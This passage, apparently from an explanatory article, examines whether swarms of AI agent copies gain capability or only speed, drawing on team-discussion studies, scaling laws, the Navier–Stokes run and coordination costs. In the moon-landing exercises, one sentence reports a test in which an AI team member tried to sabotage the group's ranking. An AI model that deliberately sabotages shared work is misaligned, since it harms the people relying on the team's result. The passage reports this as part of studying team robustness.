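| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
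| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The paper reports that teams lose up to 41.1% of the score an ideal team would get by always following the right member. That figure comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the ideal score was 47.5% and a team that didn't know who the expert was scored 28.0%. The same team was only one point behind the best single model, which means little with 100 questions. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, though they still fell short of the ideal. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the title suggests, which is that discussion wastes much of what the members know but usually leaves a team scoring little worse than one good model, except in mathematics.

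A second group of experiments tests copies more directly, because some of the teams consisted of four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or four copies of GPT-4o-mini. The teams did exercises that psychologists use with human groups, such as ranking 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent was given the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The copies had the same weights, so this agent differed from the others only in what the researchers had told it.

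Averaged over all team types, the moon-landing teams' errors were about 80% larger than the expert's, and telling them who the expert was made no clear difference. Earlier studies had found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is. In tests with teams of two to eight, the larger teams fell further behind the expert.

Pappu and colleagues attribute this to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because spacesuits regulate their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed ranking the heater eighth as a middle position. In two of the three exercises, teams whose members compromised more did significantly worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. The researchers suspect that companies' efforts to make models agreeable are partly responsible, but didn't test this. Compromise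 also had a benefit, since teams lost little when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

The two models in these exercises are old and small by 2026 standards, and newer ones may defer more sensibly. One encouraging exception was an exercise about choosing a student president, in which each agent knew hidden facts about one candidate. When the teams weren't told who knew what, their error was 66% higher than the expert baseline. When they were told, the gap fell to 17%, with an equally large margin of uncertainty. So copies may be able to combine separate observations fairly well when each has a clearly marked area of its own.

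### Can anyone merge what the copies have learned?

After a discussion, each copy's knowledge remains in its own context window. The gains last only if someone passes on what the copies learned, which can be done in several ways.

The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is through notes. Any copy can read what another has written, and their shared training makes misunderstandings less likely. Some lessons fit easily into a note. If one copy has searched part of a database and found nothing, one line is enough to spare the others the same search. A skill acquired over weeks of negotiation is much harder to write down, and a note can be hard to follow without the context its author had, as people discover when they return to their own old code. Notes also use up the reader's attention, and the moon-landing teams show that an agent can read sound advice without giving it enough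 weight.

A developer can also train one model on records of all the copies' work, then replace every copy with the updated model. For example, a million copies could do their ordinary jobs and send back only the unexpected cases, while a central cluster trains on those cases and distributes an update every few hours. A lesson from one warehouse would then reach all the others without anyone having to read about it. This depends on the records containing enough to learn from, including whether each decision turned out well. Training takes time, so the method suits lasting lessons better than the passing circumstances that interested Hayek. There is also a risk that an update would spread a bad lesson to every copy.

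The most contentious proposal is to train the copies separately and then combine their weights directly. Optimists point out that ordinary training already does something similar. Thousands of chips process different batches of data, each computes a small change to the weights, and the system combines the changes into one model. Sceptics reply that those batches come from the same dataset, whereas copies in different jobs would learn different tasks. Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

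A little calculus shows why both sides have a point. Let θ be the original weights, a and b the changes that two copies have learned, and L the model's total error on both of their jobs. If the changes are small, then

L(θ + a + b) ≈ L(θ + a) + L(θ + b) − L(θ) + aᵀHb

The first three terms on the right give the result if the two improvements added up. The last term is the interference between them, which can help or hurt. H describes how the effect of changing one weight depends on the others. If both changes are half as large, the direct benefit of each roughly halves, but the interference falls to a quarter. Combining small changes often, as in ordinary training, therefore loses little. Combining copies that have trained separately for months is riskier, and with a million copies there are about 500 billion pairs that could interfere.

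Averaging the changes instead of adding them reduces the interference, but it also dilutes rare knowledge. If only one copy in a million has learned something, averaging shrinks its change to a millionth of its size. This is a serious drawback for local knowledge, which few copies have.

Developers of open models combine separately trained versions of the same model, so some merging works in practice. But successfully merging a few versions doesn't show that a million could be merged without loss. A stricter test would train one model on all the copies' records and compare it with the merged model on every job the copies had learned.

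Kim and colleagues' data also include two related models. Llama 3.2 90B, which can process images, appears to build on the text model Llama 3.1 70B. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Extensive further training had apparently left most of the original model's mistakes in place. This similarity should make merging easier, because the versions should interfere less with each other. But it also means that copies can specialise in different jobs and still share most of the gaps they started with, which merging their weights would do little to fill.

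## Do more instances make a system more capable, or only faster?

Copies with exactly the same gaps in their knowledge can still divide a job and finish it sooner. It is harder to tell whether they can finish jobs that a single copy never would, because a group that solves a problem in two days may only have done what one agent would have done in two months. Researchers can test this by giving the single agent the extra time. If it also solves the problem, the group was only faster. This test is rarely run, since a single agent might need years to match a large swarm.

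### How much faster can a group be?

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a simple rule for parallel work. Amdahl's law splits a task into steps that have to follow one another and steps that any number of workers can share. The *serial fraction*, s, is the share of one worker's time that goes into the steps that must happen in order. N workers then finish faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

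Suppose one agent would take 100 hours to rewrite a program, and five of those hours go into settling the design at the start and testing the whole program at the end, which can't be divided among agents. The serial fraction is then 5%. Ten agents would finish in 14.5 hours, 100 agents in just under six, and 10,000 agents in five hours and about half a minute. However many agents join, the work still takes at least five hours, so it can never be done more than 20 times faster.

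Amdahl's law assumes that no two workers do the same thing. In research, people often chase the same idea or repeat each other's failures, so economists use a rule in which N workers progress N^λ times as fast as one. The *parallelisation exponent*, λ, is 1 if no work is wasted and 0 if extra workers add nothing. With λ = 0.5, 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as one, so they finish a job that would take one agent a year in 3.7 days. Because all 10,000 work throughout, they use 100 times as much labour as one agent would. With λ = 0.7, they work about 630 times as fast and finish the same job in 14 hours, using about 16 times the labour.

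The power rule has no upper limit, so a value of λ measured on small groups can be wrong for large ones. In the program example, the apparent λ is 0.84 from 1 to 10 agents, 0.39 from 10 to 100, and 0.07 from 100 to 1,000, although the task hasn't changed.

### What larger groups have gained so far

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, puts λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. He notes that this is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. The result is a little disappointing for optimists, who expected copies to work together far more smoothly than people do.

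Anyone can make a rough estimate of this kind from the times t₁ and t₂ that groups of N₁ and N₂ agents take to reach the same result:

λ = ln(t₁/t₂) / ln(N₂/N₁)

*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports a physics experiment in which swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents looked for ways to enlarge the energy gap of an exotic electronic state. On a score where 1 means no strong result, the swarms first reached 2 after 2.8, 1.2 and 0.7 hours respectively. The times for 5 and 48 agents give λ = 0.61, which is inside Ord's range.

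The results were different for harder targets. The swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents reached a score of 5 after 5.5, 2.5 and 2.5 hours, so going from 18 to 48 agents saved no time. The swarm of 18 reached 10 slightly sooner than the swarm of 48, and the swarm of 5 never reached it. The three swarms' best scores were 7.06, 10.56 and 10.76. Chance could account for much of this, since another run with 18 agents stopped at 4.39, though its set-up may have differed. Still, these results are a reason not to treat λ as a fixed property of a model, since it can depend on how difficult the goal is.

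Anthropic tested groups of up to 100 agents for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. According to Understanding AI, going from 1 to 10 agents produced the largest gain, and adding more agents helped much less. When every group had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the groups of 10 and 30 caught up when given more time.

This is roughly what Ord's estimate would predict. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, ten agents should need 6 to 10 hours to match what 100 agents do in two, and should use a third to a half as much labour. So beyond ten agents, adding more mainly made Anthropic's groups faster. The comparison between one agent and ten is more interesting, because the gain was largest there and it is unclear whether a single agent could catch up given more time.

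In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran up to 1,024 agents, all on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had six hours to rebuild a well-known program from scratch. They could run the original but not see its code, and hidden tests checked how closely their version matched its behavior. With no coordinator, each agent announced on a shared board which part it would build, merged the finished part into the common code and picked another. The researchers chose the five hardest programs in a benchmark of 200, but ran 1,024 agents on only one of them, the document converter pandoc.

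| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

On pandoc, each doubling of the group raised the share of tests passed by an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents, and by 1.4 points from 128 to 1,024. The largest group passed 1.6 times as many tests as the single agent, using about 800 times the working time (less than 1,024 times because the researchers started the agents a few at a time).

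The groups were also faster. Within half an hour, the group of 128 passed more than 30% of pandoc's tests, although only about 60 of its agents had started by then. The group of 32 reached that level within an hour and the group of 8 within an hour and a half, while the single agent was still below 30% after two hours. To find out whether the extra agents made the system more capable as well as faster, Zhan and colleagues would have had to run the single agent for about 200 days. A single agent rarely kept going for even six hours, so they added a prompt that told it to look for more work whenever it stopped.

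### Did Navier–Stokes need 10,000 agents?

OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem was about ten times larger again. It began on 1 September 2026, after OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that they used an unreleased model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the company's flagship, to work on the remaining problems. According to OpenAI, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens before they had a solution. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

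The result is that a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, within a finite time. After the 88-hour run, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a proof assistant, and checking it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that both the paper and the Lean files are public, so anyone can rerun the check. The Lean check makes an error in the reasoning unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem. TechSpot reported in September that experts outside OpenAI would review the paper. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

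Even if the proof is correct, we can't tell from the run how much the number of agents mattered. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in about a century of working time between them. If Ord's range held at this scale, most of that time went to duplicated work, and a single agent would have needed between one year (λ = 0.5) and six years (λ = 0.7). A thousand agents would have needed 12 to 18 days.

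Nobody can check these figures, because OpenAI didn't run a smaller group. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at the company, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that he had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are so expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He credited the model instead.

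Brown's view deserves some weight, since he was playing down his own speciality. But the 10% figure is a judgement, because measuring the agents' contribution would require a run with fewer of them. A share of the credit also has no clear meaning if the result needed both a very strong model and a way to try many approaches within a week.

People at OpenAI also helped. They encouraged different groups of agents to take different approaches, then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared his team's role to that of a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups". If this exchange of ideas mattered more than the number of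 agents, a much smaller group with the same help might have succeeded.

### A game that only teams finished

The best evidence that exchanging ideas can do more than save time comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. The paper compared teams of three to five identical agents with the same number of agents working alone. The teams had no coordinator or assigned roles. Team members wrote to a shared log and had instructions to each try a different approach. They could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better measured result, and even then they had to keep some variation of their own.

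Most of the tests used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small grid games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, the goal and what each control does, and what it learns on one level helps with the next. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was allowed the same number of moves on each level, whether it worked alone or in a team. For each of 25 games, the researchers ran 64 single agents and 20 teams of each size.

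Teams of five agents completed every level of a game in 8.0% of their attempts, while the best of five separate agents did so 2.2% of the time. Matching the team would have taken 33 separate agents. Teams of three succeeded in 4.6% of their attempts, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents, and matching them would have taken 13. The teams of five wrote nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, because the allowance limited moves but not reasoning. However, 33 separate agents would have written almost five times as many tokens as the team.

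In a game called LP85, none of the 64 single agents reached the end, while teams of five reached it 65% of the time. Park and colleagues describe this as a task that no single agent can solve. That is slightly too strong, since an agent with a 4.5% chance of success would have about a 5% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Even at that rate, matching a team of five would take more than 20 agents working separately.

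The overall gain came from only four of the 25 games, because the rest were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 with or without teammates. Measured by the furthest level reached, teams of five beat the best of five separate agents in 18 games and did worse in seven, by at most 0.85 of a level.

To explain the advantage, the paper describes a task as a series of m breakthroughs. Agents that work alone each have to make all of them, so the group's time is that of the agent with the shortest total. If every agent can continue from a teammate's breakthrough, the group's time is the sum of the shortest times at each stage:

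Separate agents: min (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ)

Team: min X₁ + min X₂ + … + min Xₘ

For example, say one agent needs one hour for the first level of a game and nine for the second, while another needs eight and two. Each would take ten hours alone. Together they take three, because the first agent unlocks the second level after one hour and the other finishes it in two more.

The effect grows with the number of stages. In a game with eight levels, each might take one agent an hour on average, with a breakthrough equally likely at any moment. A single agent would then have a 5% chance of finishing the game within four hours, and the chance that at least one of five separate agents finished would be 23%. A team of five that shared every breakthrough would have a 99.9% chance.

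But in this model, one agent with 20 hours would also finish 99.9% of the time. Sharing makes the team five times as fast, so λ is 1, and the team can achieve more than one agent only because there is a deadline. The model therefore predicts that a single agent with five times the budget would match a team of five.

Park and colleagues tested this on two games. In LP85, the single agent's success rate peaked at 10% with five times the usual moves, while the team finished the game 65% of the time. In SB26, the team finished 15% of the time and the best of five separate agents about 8%, while the single agent with the larger budget never finished. So the teams benefited from something other than speed. A plausible explanation is that a lone agent with a wrong theory of the game uses its extra moves to pursue that theory, while a team member can see in the log that another agent's theory works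 better.

The budget test covered only games where communication was already known to help. The single agent with five times the moves also had to fit a longer history into one context window, though the five separate agents each had their own window and still did worse than the team. When the team's five agents had to share the single agent's normal budget, they got no further than the first level of LP85 and did worse than the single agent in both games.

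Two longer tasks gave similar results. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The experiment compared 60 single agents with 20 teams of three. Each agent had three hours, so the total time was equal. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent scored 0.883. The previous record was 0.894. In the best team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and hardly changed the score. A teammate rebuilt the method from the first agent's message in the log and made it fast enough to be useful, and the third agent added a bonus for touching the walls.

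Extra time didn't close this gap either. With up to 72 hours, the best single agent reached 0.893, while the best team of four reached 0.922. But there were only two such teams for each model, compared with 12 single agents.

The other task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution known to the researchers is 2,461. One agent in the team had fallen behind with its design, but the winning program combined part of that design with part of a teammate's, which isolated agents could not have done.

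In each of these tasks, the agents could get a reliable score for partial progress. The advantage disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where the official check runs only at the end. Pairs of communicating agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, while at least one of two separate attempts succeeded 62.4% of the time. This comparison favours separate attempts, because the pair could submit only one result.

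A better model can make extra copies unnecessary. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra already do so well on ARC-AGI-3 that they have little room to improve. A stronger model had little trouble with the games that five copies of Sonnet 4.6 could seldom finish, which supports Brown's view that most of the credit belongs to the underlying model.

### Spending the same money on one agent

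Other comparisons at equal cost have had mixed results, and the gains seem to depend on the length of the task. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with two to three times the computation of a single agent completed the same share of tasks, 73.9%, on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and Jiang (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, with and without permission to start sub-agents. The permission helped most on long projects, and often made little difference or worsened results on smaller, well-defined tasks.

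*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) includes two comparisons at matched spending, both with Claude Opus 5.5. In the first, agents tried to speed up a computation on an AMD chip. After spending $300 each, a single agent had made it 1.65 times as fast and a team had made it 2.13 times as fast. The team achieved more for the same money, though each setup was run only once.

In the second, the agents worked on a program for Mac computers that an earlier team had already made about three times as fast. The single agent spent $200 over 20 hours and improved it by another 4.7%. The team of agents spent its first $200 in only eight hours and improved the program by 5.6%, so the two got nearly the same result for the same money. But the team could keep spending until the same 20-hour deadline, by which time it had spent $509 and reached 8.3%.

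A group may also be more reliable without being faster. On an optimisation problem in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team and a single agent had almost the same median search time. The team reached the target in all 20 runs and the single agent in 16, a difference that could be due to chance. The team's final results were slightly but consistently better.

### When speed becomes capability

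OpenAI says that "ultra", the multi-agent setting of GPT-5.6, helps users "finish complex tasks faster". For many users, speed is as useful as greater intelligence. A company that has to close a security hole by morning can't use an agent that would need until next month. Speed also mattered, on a smaller scale, in the Mac program, where the team and the single agent made similar progress per dollar but only the team could spend $500 before time ran out.

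Speed can also raise capability permanently if the agents use it to do AI research. A swarm that runs training experiments can bring forward the next model, which the next swarm can run on, though the current swarm's members get no smarter. Brown doubts that multi-agent work will make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. With Ord's range for λ, a threefold speed-up would take five to nine times as much research labour, and a hundredfold speed-up would take 720 to 10,000 times as much, even if computing power and waiting for experiments imposed no further limits.

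Forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement therefore depend heavily on how much extra researchers contribute. Naam compares the assumptions in two of them. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumed in 2026 that doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to λ of about 1.4, or increasing returns. Small differences in the effect of one doubling become enormous over many doublings:

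| Assumption | Effect of 2 times the labour | Effect of 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, λ = 0.5 | 1.4 times the speed | 100 times |
| Ord, λ = 0.7 | 1.6 times | 630 times |
| Eth and Davidson | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.6 times | about 330,000 times |

The last column extrapolates each rule far beyond the range anyone has tested. "Effective labour" can grow because there are more researchers or because they get better. Both forecasts also assume that improvements become harder to find as software advances, which offsets some of the growth.

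Naam thinks even Ord's range would be generous for hard problems. In his reading, the clearest experiments with larger groups show returns weaker than a power law. These returns are either *logarithmic*, where every tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points, or weaker still, where each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Pandoc fits this description, since the last three doublings added less than the earlier ones. Naam also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. He concludes that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain runaway self-improvement if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. He argues that parallel agents can help search for better settings but look much less useful for the conceptual breakthroughs he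 expects runaway self-improvement to need.

His evidence does show that more agents buy few extra points on hard tests. It is weaker evidence that the agents get in each other's way, because a score can level off simply because the remaining problems are harder. Suppose a single agent's score rises with the logarithm of the time t that it works, as a + b ln t. A group of N agents that progresses N^λ times as fast would then score

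a + b ln t + bλ ln N

This is logarithmic in N for any λ above 0, so even a group that cooperated perfectly (λ = 1) would show the logarithmic curve that Naam describes. Estimating λ requires comparing what the group gains from extra agents with what a single agent gains from extra time. The forecasts already allow for growing difficulty, so replacing their λ with a logarithmic curve from a benchmark would partly count that difficulty twice.

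Ord's range is about speed, so it avoids this problem, and it is still well below the assumptions in both forecasts. According to the summary of his interview in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible.

### Is there a ceiling on useful researchers?

Whatever the value of λ, the power rule implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

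He points out that a second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing, unlike a second copy of a factory, which produces a second set of goods. Additional researchers are useful only if they can do different work at the same time and then combine it. He calls the tools and methods that let them do this *parallelisation technology*, and counts Anthropic's software for teams of agents as an example. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. When the technology is the limit, adding researchers does nothing until it improves.

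Trammell sees two main reasons why AI research in particular would hit such a ceiling. First, experiments have serial depth, because some of the computations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each experiment. This limits the speed-up just as the five serial hours did in the Amdahl's law example. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other, learn from each other's results and spread out over the promising directions.

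Copies have an advantage because a new instance can start with the same weights and context as an existing one, without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling on capability considerably, but only once. He also thinks it is a disadvantage that copies think so similarly. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human teams, though today's AI teams are much less varied.

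The pace of progress after AI takes over AI research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelisation technology improves at least as quickly as the research workforce grows, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell doesn't claim to know which will happen, and notes that hardly anyone has studied the question.

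He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. This would show at what size the agents start mostly duplicating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. A useful addition would be to run a single agent for as many hours as one of the smaller groups used in total, to show whether the group found anything that one agent with enough time would have missed.

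## What does it cost to keep the instances informed?

Instances can avoid repeating each other's work only if they know what the others are doing. In a group of N instances, N(N − 1)/2 pairs might need to talk. Ten instances form 45 pairs, 1,000 form 499,500, and 10,000 form almost 50 million, so a group that grows tenfold has about 100 times as many pairs.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from people already working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and each new person adds to the communication needed. Copies of an AI need little training, but they still have to divide the work again and communicate with each other.

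When AI instances share a message widely, they use far more tokens reading it than writing it. Suppose each of 1,000 instances writes a 100-token update for all the others. Together they write 100,000 tokens, but each instance reads 99,900, so the group reads about 100 million. Models tend to work best within 200,000 tokens, and the updates take up about half of that. With 10,000 instances, a single round of updates would fill a million-token context window.

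Actual swarms communicate far less than this. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or three an hour. If each message had one recipient, at most about 5% of the pairs of agents had any direct contact.

### What a hierarchy saves and loses

Companies reduce the number of conversations by having people report to managers, and instances can report to coordinators in the same way. If 10,000 instances work in groups of ten, they need 1,000 coordinators. Those report to 100 higher coordinators, who report to ten, who report to one at the top. The four layers add 1,111 coordinators to the swarm, but they replace almost 50 million possible conversations with 11,110 reporting lines. No coordinator has to read more than ten reports at a time.

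The drawback is that information reaches the top only after four rounds of summarising. If each summary keeps 90% of what matters, about 66% gets through (0.9⁴), and at 80% only 41% does. Information passing between workers in distant parts of the hierarchy goes up four layers and down four, so at 90% per step only about 43% arrives.

Larger groups need fewer layers. With 100 instances per coordinator, two layers are enough, and 81% of the information would reach the top at the same rate of loss. But each coordinator would have to condense 100 reports into one, so it would probably leave more out. If each layer kept 80%, 64% would reach the top, slightly less than with four layers.

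These percentages are based on the assumption that every detail is equally likely to survive, but a coordinator leaves out what looks unimportant. A report that a factory has burned down would probably survive all four summaries, while the odd pump fault in the 10,000-document example would probably be lost in the first. A hierarchy may work well for routine management and still lose most of the clues that a discovery depends on. Its layers also have to report one after another, which adds to the serial part of the work in Amdahl's law.

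### When more instances produce less

Under Amdahl's law, extra workers may add almost nothing, but they never do harm. The computer performance analyst Neil Gunther extended it to cover systems that slow down when they grow too large. His *universal scalability law* gives the output of N instances relative to one:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The term with α represents waiting for shared resources. If only one coding agent at a time can merge its changes into a program, each additional agent makes the queue longer. The term with β represents the work of keeping the agents consistent. When one agent changes how the program stores dates, all the others have to find out and adjust their own parts. Each of the N instances can make changes that the other N − 1 must account for, so this term grows with N(N − 1). If β is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α as the serial fraction.

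This example uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.0001, which were chosen to show the shape of the curve and don't come from measurements of any AI system.

| Instances | Output relative to one instance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 |

Output peaks at √((1 − α)/β), or about 97 instances. A thousand instances produce slightly less than ten do, and 10,000 produce less than one instance does. The waiting time mostly affects the peak's height. If α were 0.01, the best size would still be about 99 instances, but they would produce 34 times as much as one.

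The law assumes that every instance has to stay consistent with every other. This is roughly true when agents all edit the same tightly connected program, but β is close to zero when they search unrelated documents for a contract clause. Even in programming, the swarm that rebuilt pandoc passed more tests with 1,024 agents than with 128. Each agent worked on its own part, so few needed to know the details of any one change.

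### Five structures with the same budget

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a group loses to coordination when it gets no extra computation. The team held the instructions, tools and computing budget constant and varied only the model and the structure of the group, which gave 260 configurations across six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The details are in the team's revised preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025).

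They compared a single agent with four kinds of group. In an *independent* group, the agents have no contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A *centralised* group has a coordinator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* group, all the agents debate and try to reach agreement. A *hybrid* group has a coordinator but also allows some direct contact between the other agents. The table gives the average score of the single agent and the relative change for two of the groups.

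| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

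Decentralised groups did better than the single agent on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but every kind of group did worse on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified. Across all benchmarks and structures, groups scored an average of 0.3% lower than the single agent, but results varied enormously.

We can see from the logs why the finance and Minecraft results differed so much. In a financial question about a merger, one agent could read the regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and made little progress on any of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could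 already see, and a third to do the crafting.

The groups also used much of their token budget on communication. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns (rounds of reasoning and response), while decentralised groups took 26.1, centralised groups 27.7 and hybrid groups 44.3. Since every system had about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, the single agent could use about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid group only about 110.

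Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, almost as fast as the number of pairs of agents. Ten agents would then need about 157 turns, which would leave 31 tokens per turn from a budget of 4,800. They conclude that with a fixed budget, reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's larger systems have far bigger budgets. A group with a hundred times as many tokens could take many more turns, so we can infer little about long projects from the limit of three or four agents.

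### Did groups really make 17 times as many errors?

The study's best-known figure is that independent groups amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised groups by a factor of 4.4. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research post (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes this as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already fails about half of the tasks.

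The preprint defines the figure as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. It also gives a simpler measure, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Both measures suggest that checking helps. For example, the share of errors that came from overlooking something already established was 16% to 25% at baseline but 8.3% in centralised groups, because the coordinator could bring the agents' findings together. So a coordinator uses extra turns but makes up for some of them by catching mistakes.

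The journal's abstract leaves out the 17-fold figure and reports a narrower result, that error amplification is linked to a greater loss of performance on tasks the single agent already does well.

### When is a single agent good enough?

The single agent's score was the most reliable predictor of whether a group would help. Once it exceeded about 45%, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. In validation on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). But each configuration there was tested on only 20 tasks, so individual scores were uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

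The averages in the table also include exceptions. Decentralised groups beat the single agent's 62.9% on office tasks, and centralised groups scored well below its 34.4% on Terminal-Bench. The 45% threshold is imprecise because one of the two coefficients used to calculate it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kim and colleagues therefore call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

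The title's claim that capable models can outgrow collaboration holds when the task stays the same, because a better model leaves a group less room to improve. But people also give better models harder work, and on a harder task the single agent may start below 45% again.

The first version of the preprint, from December 2025, made stronger claims. It covered four benchmarks and 180 configurations, and its statistical model explained 51% of the variation in held-out results. The revised version added two benchmarks, and that figure fell to 37%, or 41% with a better measure of the AI models' ability. The first version also emphasized that groups struggle on tasks with many tools. In the revised version, that effect is much smaller and is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for similarities within each benchmark. The claim that the statistical model picks the best structure in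 87% of held-out cases didn't change.

Most of the groups had only a few agents. The one experiment on group size used one, three, five, seven and nine copies of two Gemini models. The older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven copies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's decentralised groups did best with fewer. These results fit there being a best group size, but they don't show whether performance would decline in the same way in a differently organised group of 1,000.

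### When each agent holds part of the answer

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of up to 100 agents. Each agent started with a piece of the data that the others couldn't see, much like the readers of the 10,000 documents. The 30 tasks are modelled on programming exercises and fall into three levels. To find the largest number, each agent only has to send its maximum to one collector. To calculate a running total, neighbours have to pass results along a chain. To sort all the numbers, any agent may need information from any other.

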